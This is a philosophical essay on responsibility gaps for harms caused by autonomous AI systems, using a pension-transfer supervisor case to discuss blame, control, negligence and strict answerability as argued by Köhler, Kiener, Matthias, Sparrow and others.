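Like Tollon and Nyholm, Köhler traces responsibility for an unpredictable system to the choice to release or use it. He thinks it is reckless to send an armed robot into battle if nobody can predict what it will do. Users of a reliable system, by contrast, can expect it to work but cannot rule out every harm. Köhler says that users who know of such a risk are often responsible when something goes wrong, depending on how large the risk was and how bad the harm could be. But if the risk was low, the harm was not too grave, and everyone took due care, he thinks we should call the event an accident and that it is proper for no one to be responsible.

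Köhler's account is almost the opposite of the view that supervising makes one responsible for the outcome. On his account, if the risk was acceptable and everybody took due care, variant A was an accident for which nobody is to blame. If the checks were inadequate, somebody broke one of the norms for using such instruments, and the argument from breach would lead to the same result.

### Is Ruth a user?

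Köhler's norms apply to designers and users, and it is not obvious that Ruth is either. She did not choose the agent or decide to deploy it, but she could still be a user. A police handler uses the dog that the force assigns to him, because he directs it towards some end. An employer might instead let a guard dog loose in the yard and ask the night watchman to keep an eye on it. The watchman ought to call the dog off if it attacks a visitor, but it is the employer who is using it to guard the yard.

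Ruth's job is sometimes like the driver's and sometimes like the watchman's. When she answers an alert, she directs what the agent does with that record, and it is natural to say that she is using the agent. It is much less natural to say this about the tens of thousands of records that the agent transfers without asking her. For those records, the fund is using the agent, and Ruth is one of the fund's precautions.

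So in variant A, the norms about whether the agent was reliable enough for the job fall mainly on the fund, which decided to use it. Ruth's norms are about paying attention, responding and reporting, and as the case is described, she followed the instructions that covered most of these. Separating the roles of user and supervisor also shows that a good deal of the traveller's responsibility in Driver comes from her use of the car. Because she has both roles, it is easy to attribute that responsibility to her supervising.

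### When the signs point to different people

Nyholm suggests finding the human who is most responsible by asking several questions. Who supervises the car? Who can start it, stop it or take over? Whose preferences does its driving style follow? Who is better placed to observe what it does on the road? Who understands, at least in broad terms, how it works? He says we should also consider who owns the car and what roles people have.

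The philosopher Roos de Jong replies that the questions can have different answers. One person may be able to stop the car, another to update its software, and a third to observe it, while the car drives according to the preferences of a fourth. Nyholm himself mentions a traveller who sets the destination while a company determines how the car gets there. De Jong points out that the traveller and the programmer each collaborate with the car separately, and that they may have different interests and no common chain of command. If the car crashes on the way to the shops through bad luck alone, it is unclear whether to blame the person who wanted groceries or the people behind the navigation software. De Jong therefore thinks that responsibility gaps can remain even after we have identified everyone involved.

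In Ruth's case, only some of the answers to the same questions point to her. She supervised the transfer and could stop it. But the agent was following the fund's preferences, and whoever built it probably understood it better than she did. She was well placed to observe the records in her sample and those that raised an alert, but badly placed to observe the rest. So even by Nyholm's own test, it would be hasty to hold her responsible for everything the agent did.

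De Jong also worries that the blame shared among many people may not add up to the right total. This assumes that a harm of a given size calls for a given amount of blame, which is natural to think after a murder but doubtful after an accident. If no one was at fault for the neighbour's broken glass, no blame is missing when the parent gets none. Whether any is missing in Ruth's case depends on whether someone was at fault, and we can't tell that from the number of people involved.

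### What a commander controls

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich gives a more exact account of a superior's responsibility, using autonomous weapons as his example. A commander orders a drone to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets. The drone mistakes surrendering soldiers for legitimate targets and bombs them. According to the argument for a responsibility gap, the commander is not responsible because she had no control over that bombing.

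Himmelreich answers with a demanding definition of control. A person controls an outcome if she can give an order such that, in all relevantly similar situations, the outcome would occur if she gave it and would not occur if she did not. A commander who orders a reliable drone to bomb a certain compound controls whether the compound is bombed, even though the drone does the bombing. A commander who only orders a patrol does not have such control over particular targets, since in slightly different circumstances the drone might have bombed someone else or nobody. But she does control whether the drone goes on patrol, and so she controls the risk that the patrol creates.

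Himmelreich compares the commander with a killer who operates a machine that will kill one of two captives at random. The killer cannot control which of them dies, but it would be absurd to excuse him for that reason. Himmelreich holds that he is responsible partly because he controlled whether one of them would die. As in Adult/Child, the person in this example is at fault from the start. Himmelreich sees this difficulty, since a commander may have good intentions, and offers a second case. A mountain rescue leader sends rangers to save an injured climber who would otherwise die. Everyone knows the attempt is risky, and the climber and one of the rangers die. Himmelreich thinks the leader is responsible even if she is not blameworthy. Others can ask her to justify taking the risk. She would also be to blame if she had decided recklessly or negligently.

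On this account, the first person responsible for the pension fund's corrupted records is whoever ordered the transfer. That person could not choose which records the agent would corrupt, but did decide to risk it corrupting some. The risk may have been much greater than it looked. The agent corrupted one record in 7,500. If each record independently has that chance of corruption, the probability of moving 90,000 records without an error is less than one in 100,000. Whoever ordered the transfer should have asked how likely errors were across the whole transfer, not just in any one record.

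Ruth also had some control over this risk, because she could have stopped the agent, but it is less clear whether she controlled it to the same extent. Himmelreich assumes for simplicity that each level of a military hierarchy has its own domain of control, whereas at the pension fund one person can start the transfer and another can stop it. Ruth also had no warning about the twelve records, so she could have been sure of saving them only by halting the whole transfer. A manager would reasonably have asked her why she had done so when nothing seemed wrong.

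Himmelreich's account answers the objection that Ruth cannot be responsible because she had no control over those twelve records in particular, but it does not show that she is to blame. He presents control as only a partial ground of responsibility and discusses it mainly as a reason to demand an answer from someone. As with the rescue leader, blame depends on whether Ruth was careless about the risk.

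### Taking the credit

One argument for blaming the supervisor is based on how we assign praise and requires no theory of agency. Suppose the transfer had gone perfectly, and Ruth had accepted a bonus and the board's thanks. She would have had no more influence on the agent than she has in variant A. According to the argument, if supervising a project is enough to earn praise when it succeeds, it should also be enough to earn blame when it fails, and a supervisor who accepts the praise has no right to refuse the blame.

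This view has obvious appeal as a complaint about managers, but it assumes that credit and blame have the same conditions. *Generative AI Entails a Credit-Blame Asymmetry* (2023), by Porsdam Mann, Earp, Nyholm and colleagues, argues that the conditions differ. People deserve credit for a good result only if they put in effort, show some talent or make a sacrifice, but they deserve blame for a bad one if they are merely reckless or negligent. Someone who has a program write a text for her has usually done less to earn credit for it, but she is just as much at fault if she carelessly spreads the text's errors.

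There is some evidence that ordinary people judge this way. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, told 1,802 people in Britain, the United States, China and Singapore about Robin, who publishes a blog post after quickly skimming it. Depending on the version, Robin had written the post without AI, used a standard language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT), or used one adapted to Robin's own earlier writing. The post contained either useful information or harmful disinformation, and participants rated Robin's credit or blame from 0 to 100.

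Robin received less credit for writing the post with the standard model than for writing it unaided, by about 19 points in Britain, 25 in the United States and 12 in China. A programming error prevented this comparison in Singapore. Using the adapted model did not significantly reduce credit, apparently because some participants saw Robin's earlier work in the result. For harmful posts, using a model did not significantly change blame in the United States or China, but it increased blame in Britain by 11 to 13 points. Participants everywhere gave Robin more blame for a harmful post than credit for a useful one, though Earp and colleagues warn against comparing the two directly because the ratings were on different scales.

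*Intelligence brings responsibility* found a corresponding pattern in how people judged AI assistants, which they praised more than they blamed. This may be because people are reluctant to see intentions in an AI assistant and this reluctance affects blame more than praise, a possibility the paper leaves open. Whatever the cause, the pattern seems to disadvantage the user. *What Makes Creation Human?* (2026) describes people who create things with AI as bearing full responsibility for the work but having to share the credit.

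The experiment suggests that using AI does not lessen the blame for carelessness, which is relevant to variant B, where Ruth ignored an alert. It does not show that supervisors deserve blame whatever they do. In every version, including those without AI, Robin skims the post before publishing it, and participants often said that Robin should have checked it more carefully. Robin also decided to publish, whereas none of the pension records needed Ruth's approval. A fairer comparison with variant A would have Robin check the post as thoroughly as anyone could ask and still miss the disinformation, but the experiment had no such version.

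The asymmetry therefore undermines the argument from credit, but it does not clear all supervisors of blame. A supervisor can deserve blame for a failure even though she would have deserved little credit for a success, as Ruth does in B. She can also deserve some credit for a success when she would not have been to blame for a failure. On Porsdam Mann and colleagues' account, blame still requires recklessness, negligence or an intention to do harm, and accepting a bonus is none of these.

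Perhaps the argument needs only consistency, not the claim that credit and blame have the same conditions. Consistency is a reasonable requirement, but it does not justify blaming Ruth in variant A. She deserves credit for answering the alerts and checking 4,500 records whether the transfer succeeds or fails, because she did the same work in either case. She does not deserve credit for copying the other records correctly, since the agent did that. Consistency means judging her by her own contribution in both cases, and in variant A that contribution was good unless she should have seen that the checks were inadequate.

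If Ruth accepted praise for the whole transfer, she was inconsistent, but she could correct this either by accepting the blame as well or by giving up the praise. A finance minister who takes credit for a boom he did nothing to bring about looks foolish when he disowns the slump that follows, and we can fairly remind him of what he said. Yet his boasting did not cause the slump, so he should correct the mistake by giving up the credit. Ruth might similarly have to return her bonus, or at least stop saying that she moved 90,000 records. Her feeling that the project was hers would not change this. *Owning what one did not make* distinguishes whether a person feels she owns what she made with an AI system from whether it is justified to hold her responsible for it.

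The argument has more force where the supervisor claims credit for directing the work. Scientists often receive credit for papers they guided but did not write, and *Authorship Without Writing* (Hurshman, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025) compares people who use language models to such senior authors. Somebody who chose the agent, planned the transfer and designed the checks could deserve much of the praise if it went well, even if she never touched a record. She could not then simply blame the agent for a failure, because the plan she wanted credit for would be the first thing to examine. This is close to variant E, in which Ruth chose the ten minutes and the 5% herself. She is to blame if those figures were careless, whether or not anyone ever praised her, but an unlucky result does not make them careless if they were sensible given what she could have known.

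## The view that a supervisor must answer even without fault

Suppose one of the twelve pensioners finds out that Ruth supervised the transfer and calls her. In variant A, Ruth can truthfully say that she followed her instructions. But if she adds that the missing money has nothing to do with her, she seems to be making a mistake, even if she deserves no blame for the loss. A middle position between blaming Ruth for the outcome and clearing her altogether is that she owes the pensioner an answer for her part in what happened, whether or not she was at fault.

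### The lorry driver

The philosopher Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Williams used the term agent-regret for the driver's sorrow combined with his wish that his own actions had not contributed to what happened. A passer-by who saw the accident might be just as sad, but he would not feel agent-regret because his actions did not contribute to the accident.

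Kiener uses the same case in *AI and Responsibility*. He assumes that the driver took every reasonable precaution and could not have foreseen the accident. It would still be callous for the driver to tell the child's parents that it was bad luck and no concern of his. They can ask him how it happened and what care he took, and he ought to tell them. Kiener calls this strict moral answerability. Kiener (2025) has since written a book centred on the "Lorry Driver Paradox", a set of three claims about the case that are each plausible but cannot all be true.

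On his account, a person is answerable for a harm if two conditions hold:

1. She caused the harm or contributed causally to it.
2. She had a prospective obligation to guard against harm of that kind.

The driver meets both conditions, because he hit the child and everyone who drives has an obligation to guard against hitting people. Neither condition requires fault. A driver can take every reasonable precaution and still hit someone, so he can fulfil his obligation and still have to answer. Kiener says only that the two conditions are enough for answerability, so there may be other grounds for it.

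Answering, in this sense, means giving one's reasons for acting as one did. An eyewitness can report how the lorry moved, but the driver can explain why he chose that speed and what he was watching for. The answer may be short, and sometimes an acknowledgement or an apology is enough. Kiener thinks the parents are entitled to hear from the driver that he took care even if they already know it, so they are asking for more than information.

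Strict answerability resembles strict liability in law, since neither depends on the person's state of mind. But someone charged with a strict-liability offence gains nothing by showing that he was careful, whereas a strictly answerable driver who shows this has given a good answer and should not be blamed.

### Why a careful person would owe anything

Kiener starts from John Gardner's point about reasons. If a father has a reason to take his children to the beach and fails to do so, it becomes a reason to do the next best thing, such as taking them tomorrow or, if that is impossible, making it up to them in some other way. Kiener applies this to the lorry driver, who can no longer keep the child safe. At the very least, the driver must not disrespect the family by treating their loss as irrelevant to him. By answering them, he recognises that the accident has connected him with them. They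 have suffered nearly all of the harm, and their right to an answer gives them some power over him in return.

Kiener offers strict answerability as the best explanation of what we expect from people like the driver, but he does not claim to have proved it.

The comparison with the beach is imperfect because the father failed to do what he had reason to do, while the driver took all the precautions he had reason to take. Kiener responds that the outcome still fell short of what the precautions were for. This is convincing if we distinguish a duty from its purpose. Ruth had a duty to check records so that the pensioners would have an income, and they still need that income however well she checked them. But their need also gives the pension fund, and perhaps anyone else who could help, a reason to act, so it does not explain why Ruth in particular should answer to them. To explain that, Kiener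 has to rely on her connection with the harm, which is why his first condition matters.

### Who may ask, and what one may reply

Kiener analyses answerability with a concept from the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld, and Baum and colleagues apply the analysis to AI. Hohfeld said that a person has a "liability" when somebody else has the power to change her duties. This is broader than the legal liability to pay or be punished. A citizen on the jury list, for example, has no duty to come to court until the court summons her. Similarly, a person is answerable when certain other people can, by asking, oblige her to respond.

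According to Baum and colleagues, only the people whose interests the role was meant to protect have this power. The twelve pensioners therefore have it, but a curious stranger does not. Baum and colleagues also hold that people keep this power even if nobody can work out why the AI system did what it did. Ruth cannot refuse to talk to a pensioner on the grounds that she doesn't understand how the agent works, since he can still ask what she did and why.

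Several kinds of reply are open to her:

| Reply | What it claims | What Ruth might say |
|---|---|---|
| Justification | There was nothing wrong with what she did | "The checks were adequate for the risk, and I did all of them." |
| Excuse | Something fell short, but it would be unfair to blame her | "The sample was too small, but I had no way of knowing that." |
| Exemption | Guarding against this harm was not part of her role | "Your bank rejected the payment, and I don't deal with the banks." |
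| Denial | The harm did not come from the transfer | "The figure was already wrong in the old database." |
| Acknowledgement or apology | She accepts her part in what happened | "I had charge of the transfer, and I am sorry." |

The exemption and the denial are each a challenge to one of Kiener's two conditions. If either is true, Ruth is not strictly answerable for the missing pension, though it was still reasonable for the pensioner to ask. If she offers a justification or an excuse instead, she accepts that she has to answer and gives a reason not to blame her. In variant A, whether the justification or the excuse is right depends on whether the checks were adequate. If she has neither, she may be to blame. The middle position is therefore compatible with the argument from breach and adds a duty to reply.

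### Is there anything to answer for?

The philosopher David Shoemaker denies that the lorry driver is answerable. On his view, people answer for what reflects their judgment. A harm reflects someone's judgment if she still endorses her reason for causing it, or if it makes sense for her to review how she makes decisions and change that to prevent similar harms. The driver does not think he had a reason to hit anybody, and since he drove well, he has nothing to change.

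Shoemaker also objects directly to strict answerability. To be answerable for something, a person needs access to the reasons against doing it, which requires both the ability and the opportunity to respond to those reasons. If the driver could not have foreseen the child, he had no such opportunity. By the same reasoning, Ruth had no opportunity to respond to the fact that the agent was corrupting twelve particular records, because nothing brought them to her attention.

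Kiener agrees that answerability requires an opportunity but distinguishes two kinds. One is the opportunity to notice a reason and respond to it at the moment of acting. The other is the earlier opportunity to take meaningful precautions against a type of harm. Someone who has his brakes checked is already responding to the reasons against hitting people, because those reasons are why he does it. Kiener concludes that anyone with a prospective obligation to guard against a harm has an opportunity of the earlier kind, even if the harm itself is unforeseeable. Ruth had that opportunity each time she answered an alert or checked a record.

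Kiener's reply is good, but it depends on the person being able to take meaningful precautions. An employer might tell a supervisor to guard against errors but give her no means of finding them. She would then have either no opportunity or no genuine obligation to take precautions, and in either case the reply would not show that she is answerable for the errors.

The reply also leaves unclear what the driver is answerable for. If he must answer only for how he used his opportunity to take precautions, he is no different from every other careful driver on the road that day, and nobody asks them to answer. Kiener therefore needs the harm to make a difference. It may plausibly do so by giving particular people the right to ask, since the parents now have a claim on this driver that they have on no other.

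The two philosophers disagree most clearly when everybody already knows that the driver was faultless. Shoemaker would say that the driver is not answerable for the death, while Kiener would say that he still owes the parents an answer. Someone who sides with Shoemaker might still think it decent of the driver to talk to them, without wanting to call this responsibility. Kiener suggests in reply that if people reliably answered for the harms they contributed to, we might no longer need blame, except where their answers revealed a fault. Whether or not he is right, the parents' demand seems stronger than a request for kindness, because they would feel wronged if the driver refused to speak to them.

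### The research leader and her secretary agent

An example from Baum and colleagues shows why this matters for AI systems. They describe an AI agent that handles a research leader's correspondence and might go wrong in two ways. It might decline a number of meetings for her over a week, each time for a sensible reason, such as that the slot is taken. But students tend to ask at short notice, so most of the refusals go to students who need supervision. It might also repeatedly forward an unpublished manuscript to people who have some reason to see it, until the confidential work has circulated far more widely than she would have allowed. In both cases each step looks defensible, and the harm becomes visible only in the pattern.

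If the students complain, Baum and colleagues would follow Duff's principle and look at her prospective responsibility. They would ask whether the agenda she gave the agent protected what her role required her to protect, and whether she inspected and revised that agenda often enough for the risks involved. Asking whether she foresaw or controlled each refusal would be pointless, because she got the agent so that she would not have to do either.

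They also argue, in three steps, for the stronger claim that setting and maintaining the agenda is all she has to do in that role to fulfill her prospective duty.

1. Her role obliges her to guard against the harms that her activities may impose on others.
2. The agenda spells out what her role requires of her.
3. When the activity is deploying an AI agent, guarding against harm consists in specifying, monitoring and refining the conditions under which the agent acts.

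The argument depends mostly on its third step. Suppose she sees that the agent is about to send the manuscript to a journalist, and nothing in the agenda forbids it. She should obviously stop it immediately, and correcting the agenda next week would not be enough. Baum and colleagues can accept this, because they regard an agenda as a complement to stepping in, but then maintaining an agenda is only part of her duty. They add that perfunctory oversight does not count, and that if nobody can oversee the agent properly, she is obliged not to deploy it.

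What she owes afterwards depends on what went wrong. If she set a reasonable agenda and followed it up conscientiously, but the agent exposed a confidential draft in a kind of exchange nobody had reason to anticipate, she must answer to the draft's author but is not to blame. If she knew that students ask late and never told the agent to keep time for them, the agenda itself was negligent. It would also be negligent to write a good agenda and never check what the agent did. In either case, her answer may well expose her to blame. She may instead have told the agent to keep time for students and checked conscientiously, but the system failed to carry out her instruction. Baum and colleagues call this an architectural failure and say the provider must answer for it.

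In practice it can be hard to tell a reasonable agenda from a negligent one, because after almost any harm somebody can think of a rule that would have prevented it. Baum and colleagues recognise that whether an agenda covers the cases that come up is partly a matter of luck. They reply that strict answerability keeps bad luck from turning into fault. The research leader has to answer however the cases turn out, but whether her answer is a good one depends on what she could reasonably have anticipated. Strict answerability also makes it easier to be fair to her, because people can demand an explanation without first accusing her of being at fault.

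### Did Ruth cause the harm?

The research leader chose to use her agent, instructed it and benefits from its work. Ruth did not choose her agent, and in variant A her employer decided how much checking she would do. Baum and colleagues mention that an employer's rules may limit what a person can put in an agenda, but they leave aside cases in which an institution, such as a pension fund, deploys the agent. Their account applies more directly to the fund's managers, or to Ruth in variant E, than to Ruth in variant A.

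Kiener's two conditions could still apply to Ruth. She clearly meets the second, since guarding against missing pensions was the point of her job. It is harder to say whether she meets the first by contributing causally to the harm, because the agent corrupted the records and she did not stop it.

In one of Kiener's examples, Dan operates a self-driving car and must monitor it and intervene if necessary. His position resembles Ruth's, except that he contributes to the crash in a way that she does not. He chose settings that, unknown to him, make the car accelerate. In another version, he fitted tyres with less grip. Kiener does not ask whether Dan would be answerable if he had only watched, and sets aside responsibility for omissions.

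Dropping the first condition would make the view too broad, because anyone with an obligation to guard against a harm would then have to answer for it. Kiener notes that people who reject causation as a requirement will find even more people responsible. Suppose the fund had used two agents, each moving half of the records, and each agent had a supervisor who could stop only that agent. Both supervisors would have an obligation to guard against missing pensions. But if all twelve errors were in Ruth's half, it would be strange to make the other supervisor answer for them.

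It is better to count a person's failure to prevent a harm as a contribution to it if they could have prevented it. Ruth contributed because she could have stopped the agent, and the pensioners would then have been paid. The other supervisor did not contribute, because they could not have stopped Ruth's agent. An accountant down the corridor who might have been able to pull out the plug could also count as a contributor, but he does not meet Kiener's second condition because he had no obligation to guard against errors in the transfer.

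Our reactions to a similar case support this view. Suppose a driving instructor sits beside a learner and has her own brake pedal. A child runs out and the learner hits him, though nobody could have braked in time. The instructor was not driving, but we would expect her to speak to the parents, and it would be strange for her to say that she was only supervising. Ruth has, if anything, more reason to speak, because a learner can explain himself and apologise, and the agent cannot do so in a way that would satisfy the pensioners.

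So Ruth probably has to answer in variant A, but this requires extending Kiener's account, and a reader who thinks that omissions never cause anything will reject the extension. The extension also limits what she has to answer for. She can tell a pensioner which alerts she received, how she dealt with them, and what she found in her sample. She does not have to defend the fund's decision to use the agent or to check only 5% of the records. Kiener says that a person is either answerable or not, but that those who contributed more may have a stronger obligation to answer, and it may be right to approach them first. If so, the pensioners should usually start with whoever decided to run the transfer in this way. If the fund gave them Ruth's number to avoid their questions, it would be treating her unfairly, even though she owes them a reply.

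### Accepting blame in advance

Having Ruth agree beforehand to take the blame might make matters simpler for the fund. The philosophers Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed something similar for autonomous weapons. They accept that perhaps nobody is responsible for what such a weapon does, and they suggest that a person of sufficiently high military or political standing accept responsibility in advance, as a condition of holding her post. This "blank check" would cover everything the weapons did, including malfunctions, and she would be open to blame and punishment even if only the agreement connected her with the harm.

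Neither of the two comparisons they offer quite supports the proposal. The first is with a patient who consents to an operation, takes on its risks and cannot complain if one of them materialises. But the patient gives up a complaint about harm to himself, and nobody blames him for that harm. The second is with people who accept a job and take on duties they did not have before. Those duties are prospective, and the question is whether a job can also bring blame when the person has fulfilled them.

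Kiener argues that a commander cannot make herself blameworthy by agreeing to take the blame. If she was not at fault, blame is out of place, and her agreement doesn't change that, just as a person can't make herself deserve hatred by saying that she does. If she was at fault, she is to blame with or without the agreement. He argues that this is so whether blame is a judgment about a person, an emotion such as resentment, or a change in how one relates to that person, since none of these makes sense as blame unless the person did something wrong.

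Champagne and Tonkens might appeal to the law, which sometimes punishes people without fault. Kiener replies that strict criminal liability is normally for less serious offences that carry little stigma, and its burden usually falls on those who profit from the activity. A commander facing punishment for a robot's war crimes would be in a very different position. Letting her decide case by case whether to accept liability would be fairer, but if she refused, there would again be nobody to hold responsible.

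Kiener thinks that a person *can* make herself answerable by declaring that she is, either before or after the harm. He models this on promises. A promise gives its recipient a claim on the promiser, which the recipient can insist on or waive. People who have suffered a harm likewise have an interest in being owed an explanation and in deciding whether to insist on it, and a suitable person gives them this by taking responsibility. She must have been involved in developing or using the system, since an explanation from an unconnected stranger would not help and might be insulting. Kiener developed this idea on the assumption that nobody would otherwise be answerable. He now holds that many people already are, so someone who steps forward gives the victims permission to turn to her without singling her out unfairly.

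This suggests that a clause in Ruth's contract accepting blame for all errors would not make her blameworthy in variant A. It might also tempt managers to shift blame onto her. A clause requiring her to respond to pensioners who lose money is much more reasonable, provided that her employer gives her the time and information to do so. She could also volunteer to respond to them without such a clause.

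In *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI*, Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023) propose sharing the burden. They imagine a radiologist who suspects that a tumour is malignant but defers to an AI system that has a better record than his and is confident that the tumour is benign. He does not recommend a biopsy, and the patient dies of the cancer. Lang and colleagues think that clinicians, hospitals, programmers and their companies should each voluntarily take on some responsibility for such a death, beyond any blame they bear. They call this "forced supererogation", a deliberately odd phrase, since supererogatory acts go beyond duty. The radiologist made the final decision himself, so he is more closely connected to the harm than Ruth is. But sharing would help them both, because neither would have to take responsibility on everyone else's behalf.

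### Why Ruth owes more than a bystander

A bystander to the lorry accident should be sorry about it and help if he can, but we expect more of the driver. In *Mind the Gap*, Goetze (2022) makes a similar claim about the people who design autonomous systems. They are not to blame for harm the systems may cause, Goetze argues, but they are ethically required to take responsibility for the systems. Goetze calls the underlying connection "moral entanglement", meaning that a person can be so closely bound up with what something else does that it would be wrong to treat the result as unrelated to them.

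Goetze's argument is about designers, and Ruth designed nothing, but she is much more entangled with the missing pensions than the accountant down the corridor. It was her job to protect the pensioners, she was the one watching the agent, and she could have stopped it. If the accountant hears about the twelve pensioners, he can feel sorry for them and go back to work. Ruth ought to find out what she can about the errors, tell the pensioners what she did, and pass on anything that would help prevent similar errors. Some of this would be part of her job anyway, but she owes it to the pensioners whatever her employer tells her to do.

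Agent-regret also fits Ruth's position, though less well than the lorry driver's, because he regrets something he did, while she has to regret letting the agent continue, which was reasonable at the time. She might understandably lie awake thinking about the twelve records, and a colleague might rightly tell her that it was not her fault. But if she felt nothing, or no more than the accountant did, we might wonder whether she had ever regarded the pensioners as her concern.

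But such feelings are poor evidence of blame, because conscientious people often feel guilty about things they could not have prevented, while careless people feel little guilt. If the fund treated Ruth's regret as an admission of fault, it would punish her for caring about the pensioners. It would also give the next supervisor a reason to say as little as possible when a pensioner calls.

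## If the supervisor is not to blame, who is?

If the pensioners accept that Ruth took reasonable care, they may look for someone else to blame. The company that made the agent and the manager who planned the transfer could defend themselves in a similar way, since neither knew that the agent would corrupt these twelve records. The agent itself cannot answer for anything. So one objection to clearing Ruth is that nobody is then responsible for leaving twelve people without their pensions.

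### Matthias on machines that learn

The term "responsibility gap" comes from Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004). He begins with ordinary devices. A user can learn from the operating manual what a device will do, and in Matthias's view this gives her control of it and makes her responsible for the results. Even a candle has an unwritten manual. Someone who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles are not supposed to explode.

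Machines that learn disrupt this arrangement. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The executive misses a meeting, which costs a lot of money. The manufacturer can say that the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory, and that nobody could have predicted what it would do that day.

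1. We can justly hold a person responsible for what a machine does only if she has enough control over it.
2. To have control, she must know the relevant facts and be able to choose between alternatives in the light of them.
3. What a learning machine does depends partly on what it meets in use, so its maker can neither predict nor control its particular actions.
4. Its operator cannot do so either, because no manual says what the machine will do, and she often has too little time or information to supervise it.
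5. So there are actions of the machine for which we cannot justly hold anyone responsible.

The argument could apply to Ruth's agent even if it learned nothing during the transfer. Matthias points out that people cannot read what a neural network has stored and can only test it to see how it behaves.

But a gap requires more than this conclusion. Matthias also describes a NASA technician who steers a vehicle on Mars from Earth. Radio signals take twenty minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole during a sandstorm. Nobody is responsible for the loss, and society shares the cost. Matthias sees nothing wrong with that, so a gap also requires that somebody *ought* to be responsible. He says little to defend this further claim, although he may be thinking of how common such harms will become, since a society can tolerate an occasional accident more easily than a steady increase in harms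 that nobody has to answer for.

He also mentions that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without adequate warnings, but he sets this aside as a different point. His critics think it matters a great deal. They would also object to his remark that statistics do not help assign responsibility because they do not guarantee that a particular machine will work. An error rate can still help show whether using the agent was reasonable.

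### Sparrow on weapons that choose their targets

Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) does more to explain why somebody ought to be responsible. In its main example, an autonomous aircraft bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft does this for a reason, perhaps because guarding prisoners would take a lot of resources, whereas Himmelreich's drone makes a mistake. A human pilot who did what the aircraft did would face trial for a war crime.

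1. It is wrong to use a kind of weapon in war if we typically cannot justly hold anyone responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmers are not responsible for what the weapon chooses to do, unless they were negligent.
3. The commanding officer is not responsible if the weapon really chooses its own targets.
4. The weapon is not responsible, because nobody can punish it.
5. There is no other suitable candidate.
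6. So it is wrong to use such weapons in war.

Sparrow defends the second premise in two ways. The makers may have warned the army that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, in which case the army accepted that risk. And a system that learns from experience can make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. He compares holding the programmers responsible with holding parents responsible for what their children do after leaving home. He thinks that we could punish the weapon only if it suffered in a way that could move us to sympathy, and that we would owe it compensation if it turned out to be innocent.

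The third premise is the most doubtful. Sparrow accepts that an officer who orders artillery fire is responsible if the shells land in the wrong place, and he would say the same of other existing weapons. He thinks the comparison fails for a weapon that chooses targets for reasons of its own. But the officer still chose to send it, and on Köhler's account that choice may have been reckless. If it was not, the deaths start to look like the accidents that Sparrow admits will happen in any war. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, also rejects Sparrow's conclusion and argues that responsibility can be settled through the military chain of command.

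Sparrow replies by comparing autonomous weapons to child soldiers. Children can make decisions, so their commanders do not fully control what they do, but they understand too little for us to hold them responsible. He thinks the same will be true of autonomous weapons. The comparison shows well that an agent can be too independent for its commander to control and still not be responsible for what it does. However, if a commander gave rifles to children and they shot villagers, we would readily blame him for arming them, even if he did not control whom they shot.

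His first premise is also about killing. He thinks that we treat our enemies like vermin if nobody takes responsibility for their deaths, and that the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who was responsible and why. It would be much harder to show that a pension fund must never use a system that can cause a loss without anyone being at fault. Pensioners are entitled to an explanation too, but if people can be strictly answerable, as Kiener thinks, the fund's staff can owe them an explanation without being to blame.

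### Does negligence fill the gap?

Sebastian Köhler, Neil Roughley and Hanno Sauer have argued that our ordinary standards of negligence and recklessness cover most of the cases that seem to produce responsibility gaps. Peter Königs takes a similar view. As Søgaard and Stamatiou (2025) explain in *Mele's Digital Zygote*, he thinks a harm is a plausible example of a gap only if it did not result from carelessness or malice. If the manager at the pension fund chose the agent carelessly, the pensioners can blame her. If nobody was careless, it is unclear why anybody should be to blame.

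Søgaard and Stamatiou doubt that negligence can be used to decide who is to blame. They imagine a spam filter that catches an email with a child's positive HIV test. The parents never see the result, and the child dies without treatment. Negligence depends on what the developers could have foreseen, but a neural network's training starts from random numbers and can end in any of a vast number of results. Søgaard and Stamatiou conclude that nobody can separate the network's foreseeable errors from its unforeseeable ones, so we must hold its developers responsible for all of them or for none. They still deny that AI creates a responsibility gap, because they think people have the same trouble foreseeing the consequences of their own actions.

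This conclusion depends on a strict definition of foreseeability, under which an event is foreseeable if most people would consider it highly probable. Negligence does not normally require such a high probability. A driver who reads a message at the wheel will probably get home safely, but he is negligent because he can foresee a *kind* of harm that is likely enough, and bad enough, for a careful person to put the phone away. Similarly, the developers of a spam filter can foresee that it will sometimes catch an important message, even though nobody can predict which one. That is a reason to let users look through what it has caught.

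Even so, it can be hard to establish whether someone was negligent. Suppose the manager had tried the agent on 1,000 records before the transfer. If it corrupts one record in 7,500, there is about an 88% chance that the trial would have shown no errors. She would have needed to test about 22,500 records, a quarter of the database, for a 95% chance of seeing at least one error. A clean trial might have reassured a conscientious manager, though anyone who did the arithmetic would have known how little it proved. So we need to know how much testing people in her position could reasonably do, and what she planned to do about the errors that testing would miss.

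### A gap in control

Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp also deny that there are responsibility gaps. They think that when an autonomous machine causes harm, either no one is to blame or the blame belongs to people less directly involved, such as designers, manufacturers or regulators. In their view, the real problem is a lack of control. An autonomous machine should control its own behaviour well enough to keep the risk to others morally acceptable, and if it does not, there is a "control gap".

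Ruth's agent may have had such a gap. A careful clerk would stop and ask about an implausible pension, but the agent asks only when it cannot reconcile two entries. If this makes its errors too frequent or too serious, something is wrong with the transfer, even if by luck no pensioner loses money.

The two kinds of gap call for different remedies. The "blank check" that Champagne and Tonkens propose in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* would give people someone to hold responsible, but it would not make autonomous weapons safer unless it led the signer to demand better ones. The pension fund could narrow a control gap by making the agent stop at every large change in a pension. This would help next month's pensioners more than finding someone to blame would. But blame still matters, because someone may have known about the gap and used the agent anyway.

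### Gaps worth having

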